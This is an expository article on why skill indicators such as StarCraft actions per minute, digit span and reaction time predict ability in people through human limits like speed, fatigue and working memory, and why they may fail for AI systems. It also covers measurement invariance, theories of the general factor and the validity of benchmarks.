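# Skill indicators that predict ability in people only because of human bottlenecks

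## What skill indicators and human bottlenecks are

Strong players of StarCraft, a video game in which opponents build and command armies in real time, click much faster than weak ones, so a high click rate is a fair sign that a person plays well. But any simple program can click fast. According to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*, the professional Song Byung-gu beat four programs without losing a game at a 2017 tournament in Seoul, even though one of them performed 19,000 actions per minute, compared with at most about 600 for top human players.

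The click rate here is a skill indicator, an observable measure from which people infer a competence they cannot observe directly. Test scores and typing speeds are also skill indicators. An indicator's criterion is the real-world performance it is meant to predict, which for the click rate is winning games. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that the purpose of evaluation generally is prediction, and gives the example of universities, which use standardised tests because they expect the scores to predict how applicants will do once they arrive. People also make such predictions informally all the time. In a 2017 essay quoted in the blog post *Competence and Performance in Bench-marking LLMs* (2024), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described how we watch a person do one task and estimate how well they would do another.

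Such estimates often rely on a human bottleneck, a limit common to people that ties the indicator to the skill. The limit may hold back the skill itself, as when a player has a good plan but cannot give orders quickly enough to carry it out. Or it may only make the indicator hard to produce, so that mostly people who have practised for years show it. If the limit is removed, the indicator can rise without the skill. It helps to identify the binding limit, the one that determines performance in a given case, so that relaxing any other changes nothing. Speed is often the binding limit for human StarCraft players, but it was not for the programs in Seoul. Song attributed their defeat to overly cautious strategy, so even more actions per minute would hardly have helped.

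An indicator is valid to the degree that evidence supports a particular interpretation of its scores for a particular population. The American professional standards for testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes, also tie validity to the proposed use of the score, so no test is valid in itself. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that nobody would give young children the SAT, the American college admissions test, because its makers built it for older adolescents. Burden imagines a dog sitting a written intelligence test. Dogs plainly have some intelligence, but the dog scores nothing, partly because it cannot read, an ability the test takes for granted. A test can also take a limit for granted, and an AI system can pass because it lacks that limit.

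### The limits that people share

*Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) lists human limits on memory and processing so that engineers can impose them on AI systems for safety. Its premise is that machines don't necessarily share any of these limits. The limits that matter most for skill indicators are speed, fatigue, working memory, motor precision and habit.

Typing is an everyday example of the speed limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister start from an advanced typist at 120 words per minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information (one yes-or-no choice), so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They find rates of the same order across many human activities. Even a StarCraft champion issuing 1,000 commands a minute reaches only about 17 bits per second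 on their generous estimate. Expert typists slow down sharply on random letters, so a person's typing speed also carries some information about their command of the language, while a printer's speed does not. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whose objection appears in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), think the 10-bit figure holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Most skill indicators concern deliberate work, so the objection matters less here than in brain science.

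Fatigue makes it hard for people to work steadily for long periods. A proofreader tends to miss more errors in the eighth hour than in the first, so a long document without slips is a sign of training and care. Software does not tire, though it can go wrong over long tasks for other reasons, such as errors that build on one another. Fatigue and the length of the day also limit how much people can practice. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013) note in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool* that StarCraft professionals train six to nine hours a day, six days a week. There is not much room in a human day for more. DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which beat two professionals in 2018, did not have these limits. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) cites a figure of up to 200 years of play for a single version of it.

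People can hold and manipulate only a small amount of information at once, which is why they can forget a telephone number between hearing it and dialling it. Psychologists measure this capacity, called working memory, with the digit span, the longest list of digits someone can repeat without error, and many intelligence tests include the task. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 50 people and nine language models, AI systems that produce text. The people averaged 6.88 digits, while all nine models, small and large, recalled lists of twenty perfectly. A model can refer back to any earlier part of the text it is given, so repeating a list is very easy for it, and the task cannot distinguish strong models from weak ones on lists of this length.

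Motor precision limits people when they thread a needle or press a small button on a telephone while walking. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Fitts had people move quickly between confined targets. He expressed the difficulty of each movement in bits and divided it by the time the movement took. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes the resulting rate as fairly constant across conditions. People have to slow down to be more accurate, so someone who is both quick and exact has usually practised. AlphaStar avoided this limit because of its interface. According to Korzekwa, it sent coordinates and unit identifiers straight to the game instead of moving a mouse. A robot with a physical arm would still have some version of the limit.

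Habits are an unusual case because they need not limit anyone's skill. Drummers tap on tables, and the tapping is decent evidence that someone drums, although it makes no music. StarCraft players perform spam actions, which are repeated or needless commands that change nothing in the game. When Korzekwa examined a match by the professional MaNa, he found that the player's fastest bursts consisted largely of switching between two selections without giving either an order, perhaps to warm up the fingers. Korzekwa then played one match with deliberate spam and one without. He averaged 130 actions per minute with spam and 50 without, and the two matches went about equally well, though he did not try to keep spamming during combat. Such needless speed comes easily only to practised players, which is probably why it goes along with skill in people, but a programmer can add it to a bot or remove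 it with a line of code.

### What StarCraft players count

Most of the research uses StarCraft II, the 2010 sequel. Players collect resources, produce an army and try to destroy the opponent's. *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed* compares it to chess without turns, in which players see only part of the board in detail. A chess game averages 40 moves per player, while the StarCraft II games that Thompson and colleagues collected averaged 1,635.

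Actions per minute, or APM, is the number of commands a player issues divided by the length of the game in minutes. Selecting a unit, pressing a hotkey and ordering an attack all count, but moving the view usually does not. Professionals typically have a higher APM than the general public, and *Carefully Structured Compression* (2024) confirms this with replay data. Effective actions per minute, or EPM, is meant to count only commands that have an effect. For example, the replay analyser documented in Sc2gears' *APM Types* excludes many orders that the player repeats within about 0.4 seconds, and any selection that the player abandons within a quarter of a second without giving a command. Redundancy is the percentage of actions excluded.

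These rules are guesses about a player's purpose. *Actions per Minute*, a page on the players' encyclopedia Liquipedia, notes that repeating an order can be a sensible precaution on a slow connection. There is no standard formula even for plain APM, and StarCraft II swapped the labels of the two counts for a while, so older figures may be mislabeled.

Excluding spam from the count does not remove the bottleneck problem, because a program can also issue useful commands faster than any human could. A higher count also doesn't reliably identify the better program. Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, compared two bots for the original game, one averaging 207 actions per minute (APM) and the other 3,397. The slower bot, which was Weber's own, frequently won. This is only one pair, but it shows that ranking programs by APM can put the weaker one first.

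### Some terms from psychological testing

In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, an item is a single question or task on a test. Its difficulty is how often a given population fails it, or the equivalent number in a statistical model of the answers. Difficulty therefore depends on the test-takers as well as the item. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers without paper is very difficult for people but trivial for a pocket calculator.

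A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two measures move together on a scale from −1 to 1. If two players are chosen at random and both measures follow a bell curve, the player with the higher click rate is the better player about 56% of the time when *r* is 0.2, 67% when it is 0.5 and 80% when it is 0.8, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore real but nearly useless for judging an individual, while one of 0.8 is a good guide but still picks the wrong player about one time in five. Each correlation describes only the group in which it was measured.

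People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on number puzzles and spotting patterns. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. It summarises how people differ. Burden notes that researchers disagree over whether other species have a general factor. Scores on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) also correlate with each other, but Sühr and colleagues warn that the common factor might reflect only the models' size and amount of training data.

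In a speeded test, the time limit affects the scores, because many takers would answer more items correctly with more time. A pure example is a sheet of a hundred easy sums with a two-minute limit. Nearly everyone could finish it in an hour, so it measures quickness. If a machine finishes it in a millisecond, that shows only that the time limit did not constrain the machine.

Comparing scores across populations requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in each population, so equal scores mean equal ability. This condition can fail badly. Many questionnaires include pairs of opposites, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid crowds", and people who agree with one usually reject the other. Meyer and colleagues compared such opposed scales in people and in 56 language models (*GYROval*, 2026). The correlations ranged from −0.69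 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models, which tended to endorse both sides or neither. These questionnaires measure attitudes, and the failure need not involve a bottleneck, but tests of skill must meet the same condition.

### Leaked questions and gamed measures

An AI system's score can also overstate its ability because the test questions were in its training text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found this contamination in 13.8 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Changing the surface form of the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law. The obvious remedy is to write new questions and keep them private.

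Gaming is a different fault, in which people or developers work on the measure instead of the skill. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites an old finding that coaching people on particular components of intelligence tests raises their scores but makes the scores less predictive of performance on other tasks. AI developers do much the same when they tune a model to popular benchmarks. A StarCraft beginner who spam-clicks to look like a professional is gaming APM.

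A model taking a published exam may well have both of these faults and the bottleneck problem, but the bottleneck problem can also occur without the other two. A list of twenty random digits, drawn fresh for each trial, cannot have leaked, and a model needs no coaching to repeat it. The makers of the program in Seoul presumably wanted it to win, and its 19,000 actions per minute were a by-product. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how AI systems reason, lists test validity as a separate problem, because success on a benchmark may not predict real-world success in AI systems the way it does in people. Even with fresh questions and honest developers, testing for this problem requires evidence from AI systems themselves on whether those with higher scores also do better on the criterion.

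## Why a correlation found in people may fail for machines

A toy model shows how an excellent indicator in people can become useless in machines. Let a player's skill S be the smaller of two quantities:

S = min(B, K)

B is the capacity that the bottleneck restricts, such as how fast the player can give orders. K is everything else the skill needs, such as knowledge and strategy, measured on the same scale. The smaller of the two limits performance. The indicator, such as click rate, measures only B.

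| Person | B | K | S | Machine | B | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 95 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 105 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 110 | 6 | 6 |

Each of the five people knows enough to play at level 7 but is too slow to reach it. Their skill therefore equals their capacity, and the correlation between indicator and skill is 1. The machines have more capacity than they need, so their skill equals the level their knowledge allows (K), and the correlation is exactly 0. Both groups have a mean skill of 4, although the average machine has 25 times the capacity of the average person. Applying the human rule (skill equals click rate) to the machines would give an expected mean skill of 100.

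The correlations depend on the K columns as much as on the B columns. If the two fastest people knew less, with K = 3 and 4 instead of 7, the five skills would be 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4, and the correlation would fall to 0.76. If the machines' K values were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, in that order, their correlation would be 1, even though capacity would still not limit any of them. Removing a bottleneck removes one reason for a correlation, but some correlation may remain if something else links the indicator to the skill.

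### How an indicator comes to track a skill

In the toy model, the bottleneck limits both the indicator and the skill. Working memory probably limits both digit span and mental arithmetic in the same way, since someone who can hold only a few digits also loses track of the numbers to carry. Easing the bottleneck keeps raising the indicator, but it raises the skill only until something else limits it. If each of the five people gained 3 points of B, their skills would be 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7. If each gained 5 points, all five would play at level 7 and click rate would no longer predict skill.

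An indicator can also be part of the skill. Speed wins fights in a real-time game, so a program free of human limits has a real advantage if it gives useful orders faster than its opponent. It would be wrong to dismiss that speed as an artefact. But a program's speed doesn't imply that it has the rest of the skill. People acquire speed and strategy together over years of play, so a spectator who sees fast hands expects sound plans too. A program can have the speed without the strategy, as the fastest of the losing programs in Seoul did.

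Sometimes an indicator contributes nothing to the skill but is hard to produce, and the people who can produce it are mostly skilled. Economists call this a costly signal. The practised player's needless clicking is a fair example. Once anyone can produce the indicator easily, it no longer predicts skill, and the skill itself has not improved. The correlation fails more completely here than when the indicator and the skill share a limit, because lifting a shared limit improves the skill for a while.

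Many indicators mix these routes. A large vocabulary is useful in itself, but in a person it also suggests quick learning, because people have so little time to learn. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) puts the limit at well under a million hours of experience, and compares this with GPT-3, a 2020 language model whose training text would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. A model's vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of how fast it learns. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that training eliminates the correlations that make such measures predictive in people. That claim is too strong, because the paper offers no measurements across models, and the toy machines with K in order show that a correlation can persist without the bottleneck.

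A machine can also lack a human sign of competence and still be competent. Good human problem-solvers break a problem into subgoals. Griffiths attributes this to limited computation, since a system with enough of it could plan all the way to the final goal. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves and work through intermediate stages, such as completing one side. A computer with a huge lookup table needs at most 20 moves, and its solutions have little visible structure. A judge who looked for sensible subgoals would underrate the computer. Griffiths expects AI systems to show human traits where they face human constraints, which suggests checking whether a machine has the relevant constraint before treating the trait as a sign of skill.

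### Whether the bottleneck carries the whole link

It is a strong claim that an indicator predicts skill in people only because of a bottleneck, since the bottleneck might explain only part of the correlation, or none of it. One way to test the claim is to change the bottleneck in people and see what happens to the skill.

In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) tested experimentally whether reasoning depends on working memory. Earlier estimates of the correlation between the two ranged from an average of 0.48 across 86 samples to 0.85 in a later reanalysis, and some researchers had concluded that reasoning is little more than working memory. But motivation could raise both scores, and some studies had included arithmetic in both kinds of test. Hagemann's team therefore asked 60 people to solve matrix problems, which require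 finding the missing piece of a pattern, while doing one of four secondary tasks that each occupied a different part of working memory. Occupying the central executive, the part that directs attention, lowered the matrix scores, and this manipulation explained 15% of their variance.

The researchers then applied the same manipulations to tests of working memory itself, where they explained 40%. If matrix reasoning depended only on working memory, the load should have disrupted both about equally. These percentages depend on how heavy the secondary task is, so 15% is not the bottleneck's share of the human correlation. Still, the gap between the two figures is good evidence that working memory accounts for part of the correlation and something else accounts for the rest.

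Some studies try to widen the working-memory bottleneck through training. Hagemann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 87 such studies, in which training improved the trained tasks by about 0.8 standard deviations, other memory tasks by about 0.3, and reasoning, reading and arithmetic by less than 0.1. The gain on untrained memory tasks was so small that the training may hardly have widened the bottleneck. If so, the studies provide little evidence about what a wider bottleneck would do, or about whether reasoning depends on working memory.

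An indicator can correlate with a skill in people because a third factor raises both, even if no bottleneck links them. Suppose that practice improves a player's finger speed and, separately, their planning, and that speed never decides a game. Removing the limit on people's finger speed would then leave their skill unchanged. Finger speed could still fail to predict skill in machines, because a machine can be fast without practice. An indicator's failure in machines therefore does not by itself prove that a bottleneck produced the correlation in people.

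### Measurement invariance and three checks

Sühr and colleagues give the formal condition for comparing scores across populations, which they take from the psychometrician Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the test score, ξ (xi) is the underlying ability, y is a particular level of that ability, g is a group, and F is the distribution of scores. The formula means that once we know someone's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score. The toy model badly violates this condition if we treat S as the ability and B as the score. A person with a skill of 4 scores 4, while a machine with the same skill scores 95.

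In practice nobody observes the ability directly, so researchers look for signs of a breach. One check compares how the items behave in the two populations. A common model for the answer to item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where α_i is a baseline, ε_i is noise, and λ_i, the loading, shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Sühr and colleagues worked through a personality item in which people rate how inventive they are. In a human sample of 470 the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When they put the questionnaire to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. The comparison has weaknesses. It treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never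 varied.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study of the same questionnaire in three language models. The models again tended to agree with opposing statements, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points, and the five personality factors did not separate as they do in people. Yet the usual statistic for whether answers to a test's items correlate sometimes looked acceptable, so a researcher who ran only that check could miss the problem. The equivalent check for a test of skill is whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for machines.

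That comparison is awkward because the usual measure of difficulty depends on the test-takers. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, describes an alternative called the C-test, which computes the difficulty of a letter series from the complexity of the rule behind it. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. In preliminary experiments, people did worse on the more complex series. Using this measure doesn't require assuming that machines find the same things hard as people do, although the rule's complexity is only one source of difficulty.

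A more direct check is to change the bottleneck and measure the effect, as Hagemann and colleagues did with memory. This is much easier with machines. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can alter a model's parameters, training data or context, and can run each trial without the model remembering the last one. In the toy model, slowing every machine down a hundredfold would give B values from 0.9 to 1.1. Each machine's skill would then equal its capacity, and the correlation would rise from 0 to 1. If slowing a real system down leaves its performance unchanged, speed was not what limited it.

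The remaining check is to test directly whether scores predict the criterion. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some correlated negatively with it. Attitudes are again a special case, since developers often train models to give acceptable answers about them. But the method suits skills equally well, and it is the most useful of these checks for anyone who only wants to predict performance, because it requires no theory of what the test measures. However, it does not explain why a correlation exists, so nobody can be sure that the correlation will hold for next year's models.

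### Three explanations of the general factor

The general factor is the most important correlation that may or may not carry over to machines. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests. Psychologists have argued for over a century about why it exists, and their explanations have different implications for machines.

On the traditional view, people have a real general ability that causes their scores, just as the temperature of a room causes the readings of several thermometers. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) use this comparison in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* and contrast it with an economic index, which summarises an economy but causes nothing in it. They criticise the traditional view mainly because a century of research has produced no agreement on what the ability is. Candidates have included the speed of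 mental processing, working memory and even the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

In 2016, the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which they use in *What Is IQ?* to explain correlated test scores without assuming a general intelligence. They argue that solving a test item takes several mental processes. Some, such as rotating a shape in the mind, serve only one kind of test. Others serve many kinds, especially the executive attention processes that keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Test scores correlate because the tests share processes, but no single process serves every item, so they conclude that there is no general ability. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) describes executive attention as a central bottleneck on performance.

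The theory's mathematics closely resembles the toy model. In the simplified form that Conway and colleagues used for a simulation, the chance of solving an item is

P = σ(G − b) × σ(D − c)

G is the person's executive ability and D is their ability in a particular domain, such as verbal ability. The numbers b and c are the item's difficulty for each ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Suppose both difficulties are 0 and a person has weak executive ability (G = −2) but good verbal ability (D = 2). Their chance of success is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 10%. Doubling verbal ability to 4 raises it only to 12%, while raising executive ability to 2 instead brings it to 78%. Strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other, so multiplying the two probabilities acts like a softened min(B, K).

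Conway and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated people 200 independent mental processes and had them take nine tests of 100 items each. A general factor appeared in the scores although the simulation contained no general ability. The theory can therefore produce the human pattern, but evidence from real people has been less favourable. The theory requires different executive processes to contribute separately to the general factor. When the same team reanalysed three existing data sets, only one executive measure made a separate contribution. The team attributed this largely to problems with the earlier studies. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, tested 228 people and found that two kinds of attention and the speed of simple decisions together, but not separately, explained what the intelligence tests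 had in common. They allow that other executive processes might still fit the theory.

Mutualism, the remaining explanation, holds that abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands explanations better and so learns to reason better, and reasoning in turn helps the child work out new words. Van der Maas and colleagues model this with equations from ecology:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/L_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_i x_j / L_i

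Here x_i is the level of one ability, a_i is its growth rate, L_i is the limit it would reach alone, and M_ij is how strongly ability j supports it. With only two abilities and equal support m in both directions, growth stops when x₁ = L₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = L₂ + m x₁. If the limits L₁ and L₂ are unrelated and have the same variance across people, the final levels of the two abilities have a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²). Abilities with no common source can therefore end up strongly correlated, since the correlation is about 0.2 when m is 0.1 and 0.8 when m is 0.5.

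Van der Maas and colleagues show that simple versions of mutualism and of a real general ability imply exactly the same pattern of correlations, so test scores from a single occasion may not distinguish the two. Evidence about growth is more useful. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. A more recent study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren reported a similar effect between learning and reasoning, but *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* disputes that conclusion. Van der Maas and colleagues think that all three explanations may be partly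 right.

### What the explanations imply for machines

If a real general ability causes people's test scores, the tests could work for any machine that has the same ability. A high score on one test would then be a reason to expect high scores on others. But nobody can look for the ability in a machine without knowing what it is, and if it turns out to involve mitochondria, machines will not have it.

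Process overlap theory gives the clearest reason to doubt that a correlation found in people will hold for machines. If machines' executive attention never ran short, the first factor in the formula would always be close to 1. Their scores would then depend only on the second factor, and a machine's verbal score need not predict its spatial score. Conway and colleagues write only about people, but this follows from their equation. Real models do lose track of goals, and irrelevant text can distract them, so they might have a similar bottleneck, though not necessarily on the same items as people.

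On the mutualist account, the correlations arise from how skills develop. Training could produce similar correlations in a model, for instance if learning to program also improves its reasoning. But developers can add one skill late in training and leave the others mostly unchanged, which is harder to do with a child. How well one skill predicts another would then depend on the training methods, and could change when developers adopt new ones.

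Finding a general factor in machines would not show what causes it. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, expected test scores to correlate across language models, as they do across people. van der Maas et al. (2021) consider Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with hundreds of thousands of versions. They think tests of openings, tactics and endgames would quite probably yield a general factor across the versions. This factor might reflect a single source of strength, such as computing speed, or only summarise the many parts that make up a good version. If the source were speed, giving every version the same fast hardware could make the factor shrink or vanish.

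Even in people, differences between individuals are a poor guide to what happens within one person. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that followed children over time. In one of them, the structure of the test scores stayed very stable, but the children who changed broadly in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second. Across the studies, the general factor was only very weakly related to how individual children developed. There is little reason to expect the general factor to describe a machine's inner workings better than a child's.

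### The case against human tests for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that scores on human tests are not strong evidence of human-like traits in AI. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. The tests lack measurement invariance, and the traits they measure in people may also have no counterpart in a machine, because those traits summarise patterns in the lives of people with bodies and societies.

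They add that many studies could hardly have produced a negative result. In one large sample, average human personality scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many items are worded in reverse, so a model that always picks the same option also scores near the middle, and a careless researcher could report that its personality is human.

This argument is stronger for personality than for skill. A model that correctly answers an arithmetic problem has solved that problem, whatever the test measures in people. Inferring something wider from the model's answers, such as general intelligence or success in a job, is doubtful. A century of data supports that inference in people, and Sühr and colleagues are right that it requires separate data for machines.

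Hernández-Orallo raises the same issue with the choice reaction test, which measures almost pure speed. For example, a sign appears in one of four boxes on a screen, and the taker presses the matching key as quickly as possible. Faster people tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Hernández-Orallo asks whether we should expect the same of machines, since psychologists have studied the links between test items and abilities only in humans. We probably shouldn't, because a simple circuit can press the right key far faster than any person, and its speed depends on its hardware. Among language models, slower responses could even go with higher ability, since larger models often take longer to answer than smaller ones and give better answers.

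Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that a score need not measure a human trait to be useful, because it can predict performance among machines for reasons that have nothing to do with people. Sühr and colleagues partly accept this. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. The amount of computation used in training could explain many such regularities, because it tends to improve a model at many things at once. Similarly, among the toy machines whose K values rise in step with B, capacity ranks the machines perfectly even though it limits nothing.

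A stable ranking may be enough for someone choosing between two models. But Sühr and colleagues note that rankings are reliably stable only among models trained on the same data, and that other studies have found results on the original and changed test sets to be unrelated or even inversely related. This can easily happen in the toy model. The five machines with K = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a correlation of 1. Adding a sixth machine with B = 200 and K = 1, from a developer who cared only about speed, lowers the correlation to about −0.5. No person has a capacity of 200, so no such addition could disturb the correlation among the five people.

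## Speed, stamina and memory as signs of ability in people

Capacity and skill correlated perfectly among the five people in the toy model, but correlations among real people are lower and vary a good deal with the task and the group. Researchers have studied speed the longest. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton collected measurements from more than 10,000 people and assumed that quick reactions would go with mental ability. Schubert (2016) explains in *The relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* that neither Galton nor his immediate successors found a meaningful link, because their timings were unreliable and their statistics crude.

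Later researchers did find a correlation between mental speed and mental ability. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants, and Schubert gives the average correlation in that review as −0.24. It is negative because shorter times go with higher scores. With a correlation of this size, the quicker of two randomly chosen people has the higher ability about 58% of the time.

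### Reaction time and intelligence

The average covers many different tasks and groups. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, used a health survey of the Glasgow area, which represents the population much better than the student groups in many earlier studies. The 2,196 participants, aged about 30, 50 or 69, did two reaction tests on a small handheld device with a screen and five buttons. One was a choice reaction test with four digits, and the other was a simple task in which they pressed one button whenever a zero appeared. They also took a ten-minute intelligence test with 65 items on number series, mental arithmetic, vocabulary and analogies. The table gives the correlations between their reaction times and intelligence test scores.

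| Age | People | Simple reaction time | Four-choice reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 714 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | 813 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | 669 | −0.32 | −0.53 |

The choice task is the better indicator, partly because its results are more consistent. When people repeated the tasks, their two results had a correlation of 0.92 on the choice task but only 0.67 on the simple one, and this kind of random error weakens any correlation. Dividing by the square root of each task's reliability, the usual correction, gives correlations at age 50 of −0.37 for the simple task and −0.49 for the choice task. A gap remains, so the choice itself seems to matter. Hardly anyone averaged much less than 200 milliseconds on the simple task, so it also separates slow people from average ones better than it separates average people from quick ones.

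When Der and Deary pooled the three age groups, the correlation for the choice task was −0.58, stronger than in any single group, because older people were slower and also scored lower. A sample can also make the link look too weak if the participants differ little in ability, as when all of them are students. The 93 adult samples in Sheppard and Vernon's review had correlations from −0.61 to +0.06, and half of the samples had no more than 73 people. Pooling could also distort comparisons of AI models. If newer models are both faster and better than old ones, a study that mixes models from several years may find a strong correlation between speed and ability that hardly exists among the models of any one year.

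### How much of the link comes from the time limit

Der and Deary warn that their intelligence test had a time limit, so quick people may have scored higher simply because they reached more items. If this were the whole explanation, the correlation would disappear in a test without a time limit.

*How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) describes two earlier studies of whether time limits affect the correlation between mental speed and intelligence test scores. In 1986 Vernon and Kantor gave timed intelligence tests to half of their participants and untimed ones to the other half. Reaction speed correlated slightly more strongly with scores on the untimed tests, but the difference was not significant. In 2002 Wilhelm and Schulze gave 367 people both timed and untimed reasoning tests, and measured speed with simple clerical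 tasks on paper. Speed correlated with reasoning scores in both conditions, but more strongly on the timed tests. Wilhelm and Schulze concluded that a timed reasoning score partly measures speed, and so exaggerates the connection between speed and reasoning.

The studies may disagree because they measured speed differently. Clerical tasks on paper resemble a timed test more than pressing a button does, because they also require people to work through a page against the clock.

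Borter's team took another approach with 200 people aged 17 to 30. The participants had three or four minutes for each part of a test made of figure puzzles, and the researchers removed the effect of the limit statistically. They assumed that each answer depends on reasoning and, towards the end of each part, also on whether the person is running out of time. The weight of this second influence on item i is

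λ_i = e^(i − 1.5) / (1 + e^(i − 1.5))

where i counts from the first item that at least one person failed to reach. The weights begin at 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82 and approach 1, before a further adjustment for how much the answers to each item vary. The correlation between reaction time and reasoning was −0.42 without this correction and −0.32 with it. Borter and colleagues call the decrease slight. In terms of shared variance, though, it is a fall from about 18% to about 10%, so ignoring the time limit makes speed seem a considerably better indicator than it is.

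They then separated two components of reaction time. Participants responded to a signal that could appear in one, two or four places, and took on average 263, 321 and 402 milliseconds respectively. One component was the same in all three versions and presumably covers seeing the signal and moving the finger. It had almost no correlation with reasoning (−0.07), but it predicted how people coped with the time limit (−0.29). The other component grew with the number of places. It had a correlation of −0.48 with reasoning and practically no correlation with how people coped with the time limit.

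Schubert's results weaken the suggestion by Borter and colleagues that the second component measures the speed of decisions. She had 40 people do a similar task and fitted a model that divides each response time into the decision itself and everything else. Extra choices barely changed the speed of the decision but lengthened everything else, probably because people needed more time to take in the display or prepare the right finger. The useful part of reaction time may therefore measure something other than decision speed. A machine's raw response time is more like the first component, which is almost unrelated to reasoning ability even in people.

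Motor speed can affect older people's scores on intelligence tests. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* reports on adults from youth to early old age who did 18 reaction tasks. Older participants scored lower on most intelligence measures. Statistically, the time they spent on things other than deciding, especially moving, accounted for these differences, while speed of thought showed no steady decline with age. Slow movement apparently acted as a bottleneck that made the older participants seem less able than they were.

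### Accuracy late in a long test

Stamina is harder to isolate, because the later questions in a test are often harder than the early ones. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, avoids this problem by giving students different booklets at random, so that the same question comes early for some and late for others. Any difference in the question's success rate must then come from its position.

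*The Leaning Tower of Pisa* (Borghans and Schils, 2012) used the booklets to divide a score into a starting level and a decline, and attributed the starting level to cognitive ability and the decline to personality traits. *An international comparison of students' ability to endure fatigue and maintain motivation* (Borgonovi and Biecek, 2016) examined the decline in more than 450,000 students from over 60 countries. The decline tended to be steeper among boys, among students from poorer backgrounds and in the reading part of the test.

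Stamina can determine who scores higher on a test. Suppose Anna has an 80% chance of answering the first question correctly and loses one percentage point with every question after that, while Ben has a 70% chance throughout. On a test of 10 questions, Anna can expect 7.6 correct answers and Ben 7. On a test of 40 questions, Anna can expect about 24 and Ben 28, so the longer test reverses their order. A program that never tires and always has a 60% chance would also get about 24 on the long test, matching Anna's score even though she can answer many more of the questions when fresh. This violates measurement invariance, and here it makes the program look more able relative to Anna than it is.

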